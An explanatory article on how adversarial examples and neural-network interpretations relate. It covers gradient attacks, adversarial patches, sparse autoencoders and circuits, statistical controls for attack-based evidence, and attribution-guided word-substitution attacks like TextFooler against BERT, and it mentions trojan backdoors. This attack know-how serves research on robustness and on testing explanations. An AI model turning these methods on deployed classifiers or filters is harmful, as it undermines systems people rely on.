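# Interpretability and adversarial examples: using explanations of neural networks to build inputs that fool them, and using such inputs to test the explanations

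## What are adversarial examples, and what is an interpretation of a neural network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning model gives an output a competent human would call wrong. An interpretation, or explanation, of a neural network is a claim about what the network, or some part of it, responds to or computes. Researchers can use an explanation to find an input that will fool the network, and they can test an explanation by searching for difficult inputs on which it is false.

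### Activations, logits and gradients

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel in each colour. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible label, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels, and produces a logit for every token that might come next.

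Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists its rate of change with respect to each weight, and moving every weight a little against its gradient lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. For an image, it then measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Much of the connection between adversarial examples and interpretability comes from this input gradient, which an attacker can follow to make the network fail and a researcher can draw as a picture of which pixels matter.

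### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels $x$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

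Here $f$ is the classifier, $\|r\|_2$ is the overall size of the change, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the allowed range. With "ostrich" as the target, AlexNet labelled varied photographs as ostriches, although each altered picture was hard to tell from its original. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the whole range of pixel brightness, to handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but about half still received the correct label. Changes of about 0.06 found by the search reduced accuracy to zero.

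Most later work turns the problem round, fixing the size of the change and looking for the greatest damage. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than $\varepsilon$. This bound is a stand-in for human judgement. If the change were large enough to turn the panda in a photograph into a gibbon, the label "gibbon" would no longer be a mistake.

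A single step is often enough to solve the problem approximately. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This changed a classifier's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" with $\varepsilon=0.007$, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps of this kind and moves the result back inside the permitted set after each one.

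Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and an attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon=0.007$ and $m=0.1$, the output moves by 0.07 for a hundred inputs and by 7 for ten thousand. Each pixel changes too little to see, but the changes all push the output in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

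*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the narrow sense of the term, a natural-looking input a very short distance from a real one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some original. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways nobody could detect. A looser rule permits visible changes as long as they preserve the content. For instance, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture to get past automated matching, because the viewers don't mind. Even looser rules let the attacker submit anything that would pass for a real input, or any input at all. The wider definition matters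 for interpretability because people can name a visible object, whereas a shift of 0.007 per pixel looks like noise and gives them little to describe.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong output, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat; an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than "cat". They differ in reach as well. The attacks above fit one image each, and a new image requires a new calculation. A universal attack uses a single change for nearly all inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for one pattern $v$ that satisfies

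$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\ne \hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the network's label for $x$, $\xi$ bounds the size of the pattern and $1-\delta$ is the share of images whose label must change. For six image classifiers they found patterns, each almost invisible, that changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of images that had played no part in the search.

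An attack can be universal, targeted and plainly visible at once. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a small round image to make classifiers output "toaster" on average over many background photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was printed as a sticker and placed beside the banana, the classifier output "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, inserted into images in the same way, was much less effective. Their explanation is that a classifier must choose one label for a scene with several objects, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

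Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, sometimes a limited number of times. Attacks transfer between models, so hiding the weights protects a model less than one might expect. A universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one network changed more than half of the labels on each of the five others they tried. Interpreting a network's internal parts nearly always requires white-box access.

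### Kinds of interpretation

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, counts as an interpretability method any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, sets a more demanding standard, under which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Arbitrary inputs include adversarial ones, so an explanation that is accurate on ordinary data but not on adversarial inputs does not meet the predictive part of that standard.

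**Attribution** gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest score for pixel $i$ is the gradient of the chosen label's logit with respect to that pixel, and a picture of all the scores is a saliency map. If a classifier labels a photograph "fish" and the map is brightest over the angler's hands, the network may have learned to recognise fish by the fingers that hold them, a shortcut that Sharkey and colleagues report from earlier research. Attribution shows which parts of the input matter, but not how the network uses them. A gradient is also a local measure, so it describes only the effect of a very small change, and a larger change may have a different effect.

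In **feature visualisation**, researchers choose a neuron inside the network and synthesise an image $x^*=\arg\max_x a(x)$ that makes its activation $a$ as large as possible, usually by following the gradient from random noise. If the result is full of dog snouts, the neuron may detect dogs. The procedure is close to an adversarial attack, except that the image doesn't have to stay near a real one. However, Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that real images that strongly activate a neuron can help people predict its responses better than synthesised ones do.

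**Labelled neurons** come from running a large set of images or texts through the network and recording what activates each neuron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that is strongly active at the word "blue" and nearly silent elsewhere. If raising or lowering its activation also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, the label "blue" is well supported. When people have already marked every object in a set of images, researchers can score a label by how much the regions where the neuron is active overlap with the regions that carry the label. A neuron that also responds to something absent from the data will seem more selective than it is.

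Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of inputs that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then responds to more than one feature, and the arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and researchers dispute whether superposition makes networks easier to attack.

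Szegedy and colleagues cast doubt on interpreting neurons one at a time in the same 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They compared the images that most strongly activated individual neurons with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. The sets for random directions looked just as coherent. On handwritten digits, for example, the top images for one neuron shared diagonal strokes, and those for one random direction shared loops at the lower left. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is the right unit to explain.

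**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are small additional networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features. An SAE takes the vector $h$ of activations at one place in a model and rewrites it in two steps:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}) \quad\text{(encoder)}, \qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{out}}z \quad\text{(decoder)}$$

The code $z$ has several times as many entries as $h$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets many of them to zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of feature directions. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

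$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers usually fix the length of each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of $z$ and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making $z$ any sparser.

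The equations yield directions without labels, so a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. For example, a feature that is active on "bank" in sentences about loans but not in sentences about rivers could reasonably be labeled "financial institution". Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, or a simplified stand-in for the model, matches what the model does. Even if its features have reasonable labels, an SAE can be unfaithful because it leaves out a lot. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A transcoder is a related sparse network that imitates a layer, using readable features to compute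 the layer's output from its input.

**Circuits** are explanations of how parts work together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a particular task. The main test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average. In resample ablation, the researcher substitutes the output that the component gave on another input. The importance of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is the resulting drop in some measure of performance $M$:

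$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x)\ \text{with}\ S\ \text{ablated}\big)$$

Automated searches apply this to one connection after another and discard those whose ablation barely changes $M$.

The standard example of a circuit comes from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers have components called attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, another head, the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of C. A circuit is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient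 at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

They also say that, as of 2026, researchers can extract millions of features from large models and trace circuits for single prompts, but often judge the results by whether they seem plausible. They add that the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer is largely untested. Räuker and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2022, insisting that interpretability techniques generate hypotheses rather than conclusions.

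### Two uses

Adversarial inputs offer two ways to test such hypotheses. The first is to use the explanation to build an input. If a neuron's label is right and the neuron supports a certain class, then adding the labelled object to a picture should push the network towards that class. In a copy/paste attack, the attacker pastes one natural image into another to cause a misclassification predicted from the explanation. It is harder than it seems to determine what a successful attack proves. The second way is to attack the explanation itself, by searching for inputs on which the saliency map, label or circuit no longer matches the network.

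Both were studied separately before they were studied together. *SHLIME* (2025), a paper on attacks against attribution methods, briefly describes two early uses of adversarial inputs to test explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou in 2018, and Dombrowski and colleagues in 2019, made imperceptible changes to inputs that sharply altered the explanations. In the 2018 work, the predictions could stay the same. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) already listed adversarial examples among the methods for interpreting networks because they reveal where a network is vulnerable.

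Räuker and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to survey the connections between interpretability and the study of adversarial examples, and they named four. First, more interpretable networks tend to be more robust to attack. Second, more robust networks tend to be more interpretable. Third, interpretability tools can help to design attacks, which is a rigorous way to show that the tools are useful. Fourth, adversarial examples can serve as interpretability tools, for instance to detect trojans, which are flaws that someone plants in a model during training so that a chosen trigger in the input causes a chosen wrong output. Elsewhere, the survey lists searching for inputs that break an explanation as one way to measure how far an interpretation can be trusted. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, argued in a 2023 series of posts that the two subjects cannot be studied separately.

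The second use now extends to newer kinds of explanation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the fragility of interpretable replacement networks, which researchers analyse in place of the original model because they are easier to understand. According to its ethics statement, the results could help someone make an interpretation misleading, but they also let practitioners certify when an interpretation is trustworthy.

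## What does it show when an explanation helps someone fool the network?

People who treat a successful attack as evidence for an explanation rely on a short argument:

1. An interpretation of a network implies predictions about how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried yet.
2. An attack that someone designs from the interpretation is one of those predictions.
3. A correct prediction is evidence for whatever implied it, so a successful attack supports the interpretation.

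Not every published interpretation meets the first condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts, counts an explanation of a network's mechanisms as valid only if it yields testable predictions. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers relied too heavily on intuitions about individual examples, and that this had already produced misleading conclusions. Intuition is a poor guide here because interpretability methods can return plausible results when there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those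 activations could partly predict the sentiment. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.)

An attack is most useful for testing two interpretations when they predict different results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish. In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". The neuron might detect doctors or it might detect men, and sentences from the training data can't show which because they fit both interpretations. A sentence about a doctor who is clearly a woman should fool the model into using "el" if the neuron detects doctors, but not if it detects men.

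Stephen Casper argues for attacks as part of a wider complaint that researchers often say what their results seem to mean without testing it. Casper accepts three kinds of rigorous test. Researchers can use an interpretation to predict how a system will handle unfamiliar inputs, which includes designing adversarial examples and discovering trojans. They can use it to edit the system, for instance to remove a trojan cleanly. Or they can replace all or part of the system with something simpler that they have reverse-engineered from it, such as a decision tree or a short program. These cover the available options, since researchers can work on the inputs, work on the system or replace it.

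Casper's example is a neuron whose feature visualisation looks like dogs. That picture only suggests a hypothesis. Finding that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is still not enough, because such a neuron may be doing something more complicated. Casper is satisfied when removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, including dogs in unfamiliar kinds of picture, and leaves everything else intact.

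### How much a success counts

A correct prediction is weak evidence for a claim when it would probably have come true even if the claim were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo builds a theory of evidence on this point in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She argues that data agreeing with a claim are bad evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little chance of exposing a flaw. So to judge whether a successful attack supports an interpretation, we have to ask how often the attack would have worked if the interpretation were false.

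Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the interpretation is true and $S$ the event that the attack succeeds. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid S)}{P(\text{not }H\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid H)}{P(S\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose that the interpretation has a 50% chance of being true before the test, and that the attack would work 60% of the time if it were true. A control attack, built in the same way but without the interpretation, works 10% of the time, which estimates how often the attack would work if the interpretation were false. A success then multiplies the odds by six, raising the probability that the interpretation is true from 50% to about 86%. If the control had worked 50% of the time, the same success would have raised the probability only to about 55%.

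The control's success rate is an imperfect estimate because the interpretation could be false in many ways. Some rival interpretations also predict that the attack will succeed, so its success is not evidence against them. This is a practical problem, since Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive studies of small networks that found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose that a random patch fools a classifier 5% of the time. If someone tries ten random patches, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

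$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Suppose also that a patch chosen with a correct interpretation works 60% of the time, so that at least one of ten such patches is almost certain to work. A report that "we found a patch that works" then multiplies the odds that the interpretation is correct by only about 2.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 71%. A single success on a single attempt would have raised it to 92%. If the researcher also discloses that the other nine patches failed, the probability falls to about 0.5%, because a correct interpretation should have produced around six successes.

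Mayo describes a case of selective reporting in medicine. Researchers at Duke University said their model could predict which chemotherapy would help a patient, but they had dropped more than half of the original samples, keeping those that fitted the model best. When another group kept the training and test data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

Research on copy/paste attacks also involves a good deal of selection, though the researchers disclose it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) allowed themselves ten natural patches for most of their attacks. They illustrated each attack with the six images, out of 50, on which the pasted object most increased the classifier's confidence in the wrong class, and they called the evaluation a proof of concept. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022)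 automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. For each of 5,000 pairs of similar classes, their program picked 300 candidate patches, tried each on 50 images and kept the best ten. In all but one pair, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one image. But ten patches and 50 images give 500 chances for this to happen, so even if each chance had an independent 1% probability of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. A more informative result is that 6.9% of the patches they kept worked at least half the time.

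Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing patches on one set of images, measuring their success on another, and reporting every patch they tested on the second set.

### What a control has to rule out

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) attacked CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and ran several controls. They described CLIP's neurons in words and used the descriptions to find things that CLIP wrongly associates with a given class. They then had an image generator draw, for example, dogs together with things that should push CLIP towards "deer". On average, 22.7% of these pictures fooled CLIP.

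They ran the same procedure with randomly chosen neurons, and 0.3 pictures in 100 succeeded, so CLIP does not simply fail on strange generated pictures. In a second control, they ignored the neurons and picked words whose representations in CLIP lay closest to the difference between the two class names. This succeeded 3.3 times in 100, so the neurons added something beyond CLIP's text representations. In a third, they measured each neuron's influence differently, by how much CLIP's output changed when they ablated it, and descriptions based on this measure succeeded 6.3 times in 100. The original procedure's success rate was about 76 times that of the first control, seven times that of the second and less than four times that of the third, and each ratio supports a different claim.

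The results are less convincing for other classes. When the goal was to make CLIP mistake birds for frogs, the neuron descriptions averaged 8.0 successes and the similar words 5.0, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 2.9 over three runs. This difference could easily be due to chance.

A control also has to involve the same classes and the same amount of selection as the attack. For their 2022 attack, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell compared their patches with pieces cut from the middle of images of the target class, which they screened just as strictly. These pieces succeeded 10.4% of the time. In the 2021 experiments, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used similar pieces but did not screen them and chose the target classes at random, and the classifier's average confidence in the target was only 0.18%. These are different measures, but using the 2021 baseline for the 2022 attack would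 greatly exaggerate what the attack proved. Even the 10.4% is not quite the right number to use in Bayes' rule, because it comes from patches that show the target class, which one would expect to work. A false interpretation would lead to patches of some irrelevant object.

### Named qualities and hidden patterns

An attack can succeed for a reason other than the one its designer gives. Suppose someone optimises a patch until it fools a classifier, and the patch looks to people like coloured balls. The optimisation may also have left a faint pattern that no person would notice, and that pattern may be what fools the network. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues ask whether such "hidden motifs" explain the success of their own attacks.

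As a control, they replaced the optimised patch with an ordinary photograph of the object that the person had named, for example by pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee. If the photograph also fools the network, the success does not depend on a pattern that the optimiser added. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues, so the sticker's resemblance to a toaster is at best a small part of why it works.

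Natural photographs have accidental properties of their own. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell found that pasting cats into pictures of envelopes makes a classifier label them "carton", and they attribute this to bias in the training data. Before accepting that cats are responsible, one would want to try some alternatives:

- a plain grey rectangle of the same size in the same place, in case the patch works by covering part of the envelope
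- photographs of dogs and rabbits, in case any furry animal will do
- cats of many colours and in many poses, in case one photograph is unusual
- a photograph of a cat cut into small squares and shuffled, in case the texture of the fur is enough without the shape of the animal

If most of the intact cats fool the network and the shuffled ones don't, the description "cat" is well supported. If the shuffled cats fool it just as well, "fur texture" is a better description, and it leads to different predictions about fur coats and rugs.

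### When the attack fails

In the earlier example, where the attack works 60% of the time if the interpretation is true and 10% if it is false, one failure lowers the probability that the interpretation is true from 50% to 31%. If the attack works only 20% of the time even when the interpretation is true, a failure lowers that probability only to 47%. Gandelsman and colleagues' attack on dogs and deer is about this unreliable, so one unsuccessful picture is almost no evidence about whether their neuron descriptions are correct.

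Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine described the general difficulty, which is that a hypothesis produces predictions only in combination with other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a scientist can therefore respond to a failed prediction by giving up one of those assumptions instead of the hypothesis. An attack on a network can fail for at least three reasons.

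When an attack based on an explanation fails, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be correct but poorly reflected in the attack. Gandelsman and colleagues warn that the language model that writes their image descriptions sometimes leaves out the object that should be in the picture, and that the image generator may drop an important element.

Finally, the network may have redundant mechanisms. In CLIP, many neurons encode the same concept, and when researchers disable some components of a network, others often compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues measured this by averaging out a whole layer of neurons in two ways. CLIP still labelled 52.3% of images correctly when later parts of the network could react to the change, but 29.6% when the researchers averaged out only the influence that reaches the output through later attention heads. Redundancy can also hinder an attack, because the pasted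 object may activate the right neuron and push the output towards the wrong class while other neurons push it back.

Measurements inside the network can help distinguish these cases. If the picture contains the objects the label describes but the neuron does not activate, the label is probably wrong. If the neuron activates but the output does not change, the label may be right, and the mistake may lie in the claim about how the neuron affects the output.

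### Refuting a claim and confirming it

How much one unexpected input matters depends on whether the interpretation is meant to hold for all inputs or only for typical ones. A single text that activates a neuron without mentioning a doctor refutes the claim "This neuron is active only when the text mentions a doctor." It does not refute "When this neuron is active, the text usually mentions a doctor," because only frequent exceptions would count against that claim. An adversarial search looks specifically for exceptions, so it reveals little about how common they are.

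Successful predictions can't prove that an interpretation holds for every input, but testing it on random inputs can support a precise claim about typical ones. If an interpretation is right on 300 inputs drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 1% of inputs of that kind. This is reassuring if future inputs will also be random, but less so if an attacker chooses them, because the attacker needs to find only one input where the interpretation is wrong.

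Many disputes about whether an interpretation has "failed" are about what its author claimed. This matters particularly for circuits, which some researchers now test on worst-case inputs. Sharkey and colleagues list evaluating interpretability methods on their average and worst cases, instead of their best ones, as an open problem.

### Exploiting a network without understanding it

One objection to the argument is that fooling a network doesn't require understanding it. Projected gradient descent fools image classifiers very reliably, even if the person running it has no idea what the network has learned. If attacks succeed without interpretations, it seems odd to treat a successful attack as a sign that an interpretation is right.

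The reply is that the argument applies only to attacks that someone derived from an interpretation. Gradient search recalculates the answer from the weights for each new image, so nobody has to predict anything. A person who says "put a cat on the envelope" has made a prediction before seeing the result, and can apply it to new envelopes without access to the weights. Gandelsman and colleagues similarly note that their own method involves no optimisation against CLIP's output, so they propose using its success rate to compare interpretability techniques.

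In an interview with Daniel Filan, Casper said that someone who can exploit a network through their understanding of it has understood it very well. Casper also thought that knowing which inputs fool a network is already a kind of interpretation, though perhaps not a rich one. Filan gave the example of a program that researchers trained to beat the best Go-playing systems. The program was a weak player in general, and its training required no theory of its opponents, yet decent human players could study its games and copy the strategy. Filan took this as a good sign that people had understood something about the systems it defeated.

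This reply is sound, but it depends on the interpretation having done the work. Someone who tries hundreds of objects and keeps those that fool the network has carried out a search, even if each attempt began with an interpretation. The fair comparison is with a person who has the same number of attempts and no interpretability tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made a comparison of this kind for predicting a model's behaviour, and proved a limit on what a tool can add:

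$$G\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

Here $G$ is how much the tool raises the best accuracy achievable in predicting the model's output on a new input. $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about that output to someone who already has the new input, a record of the model's past inputs and outputs, and any explanation the model gives of itself. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot improve the best predictions, however accurate they are.

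Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on up to four of ten listed facts. A more capable language model then predicted further decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. When the small models had learned to explain their rules accurately, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool. When the small models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy over the ten examples alone.

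## How do attribution scores guide the choice of what to change in an input?

Zhong and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution helped a little in predicting a model's outputs. An attacker can also use it to choose where to start, because a part of the input that contributed a lot to the right answer is a natural target. In most attribution-based attacks, the attacker scores each part of the input, changes the part with the highest score, runs the model on the result, and repeats these steps until the output is wrong or the attacker reaches the limit on changes.

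Suppose a model judges film reviews by adding up a score for each word, and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. One review contains "clever" (+1.5), "slow" (−1.0) and "ending" (+0.1), and its other words score zero. The total is +0.6, so the model labels the review positive. If the attacker replaces "clever" with a synonym that scores +0.4, the total falls to −0.5 and the label changes to negative, although the review means much the same. Replacing "ending" with a word that scores −0.1 only lowers the total to +0.4, so the label stays positive.

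In a linear model like this one, each score is the word's exact contribution. But the attacker gains the difference between a word's score and its replacement's, so the word with the highest score isn't always the best one to replace. If the only synonym for "clever" scored +1.4, using it would leave the total at +0.5. Replacing "slow" with a word that scored −1.8 would bring the total to −0.2, even though "slow" already had a negative score.

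### Changing a few pixels

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used a saliency map to change a few pixels a lot. Let $F_j(X)$ be the network's output for class $j$ on image $X$, and let $t$ be the class the attacker wants. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$S(X,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i}<0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

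A pixel's score is the amount that brightening it would raise the output for the target class, multiplied by the amount that it would lower the combined output for the other classes. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would instead lower the target output or raise the combined output for the others. The two amounts differ only if the outputs are raw scores such as logits, because probabilities add up to one and a rise in one means an equal fall in the rest. The attack brightens the chosen pixels, recalculates the scores on the altered image and repeats.

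Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack chooses pixels in pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, brightening one pixel raises the target output at a rate of 5 but also raises the other outputs at 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the target at 0.5 and the others at 6. Each pixel alone scores zero, but together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

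On a classifier of handwritten digits, this attack turned a digit into any other chosen digit 97.10% of the time. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. When the attack started from a blank image, its results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits, so for these classes the scores partly followed the shapes that people use. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the method requires a lot of computation for large images. A digit of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels.

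An attack on a few pixels usually changes each of them a lot, so the gradient can be a poor guide. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, on networks trained to resist changes to a few pixels, an attack that followed the gradient failed on 75–84% of images. Sparse-RS, which picks pixels and colours at random, failed on only 35–61%. However, random search is slow on networks whose gradients are informative. The paper's new attack therefore uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It draws candidate pixels from the gradient, sets each one to an extreme value according to the gradient's sign, and uses the loss to choose which changes to keep.

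Gradient maps are noisy for ordinary networks and sparse for networks trained on adversarial examples. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces the sparsity to the training. If an attacker can shift each pixel by a tiny $\varepsilon$, the worst shift raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against that attacker penalises this sum, which pushes many of the values towards zero, as a similar penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. The mathematical result covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and vanishing $\varepsilon$. This explanation does not guarantee that the brightest pixels in a sparse map are the best ones to change by a large amount, though such a map may be easier to read.

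### Replacing words

To alter a text, an attacker has to replace, delete or misspell words, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the text. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each has $6^{20}-1$ altered versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Attackers therefore use attribution scores to decide which words to try first.

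Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced an attack called TextFooler, which measures a word's importance by deleting it. If $F_Y(X)$ is the model's score for the correct label $Y$ on text $X$, the importance of word $w_i$ is

$$I_{w_i}=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X\setminus w_i)$$

When deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It then goes through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the". For each word it collects up to 50 close synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tests the rest on the model. If any produce a wrong label, TextFooler uses whichever of those best preserves the meaning. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word. The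 attack needs only the model's output scores, so it works without access to the weights.

For example, one model's judgement of a film review went from negative to positive when "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". TextFooler cut the accuracy of Google's language model BERT on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing 13.9% of the words. Some of the changes probably altered the meaning. In a separate check on film reviews, people gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time.

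Probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS), from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes account of the replacement as well as the original word. The saliency $S_i$ of a word is the fall in the probability of the correct label when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. $\Delta P_i^*$ is the fall that the most damaging synonym causes. The attack replaces words in descending order of

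$$H_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\;\Delta P_i^*$$

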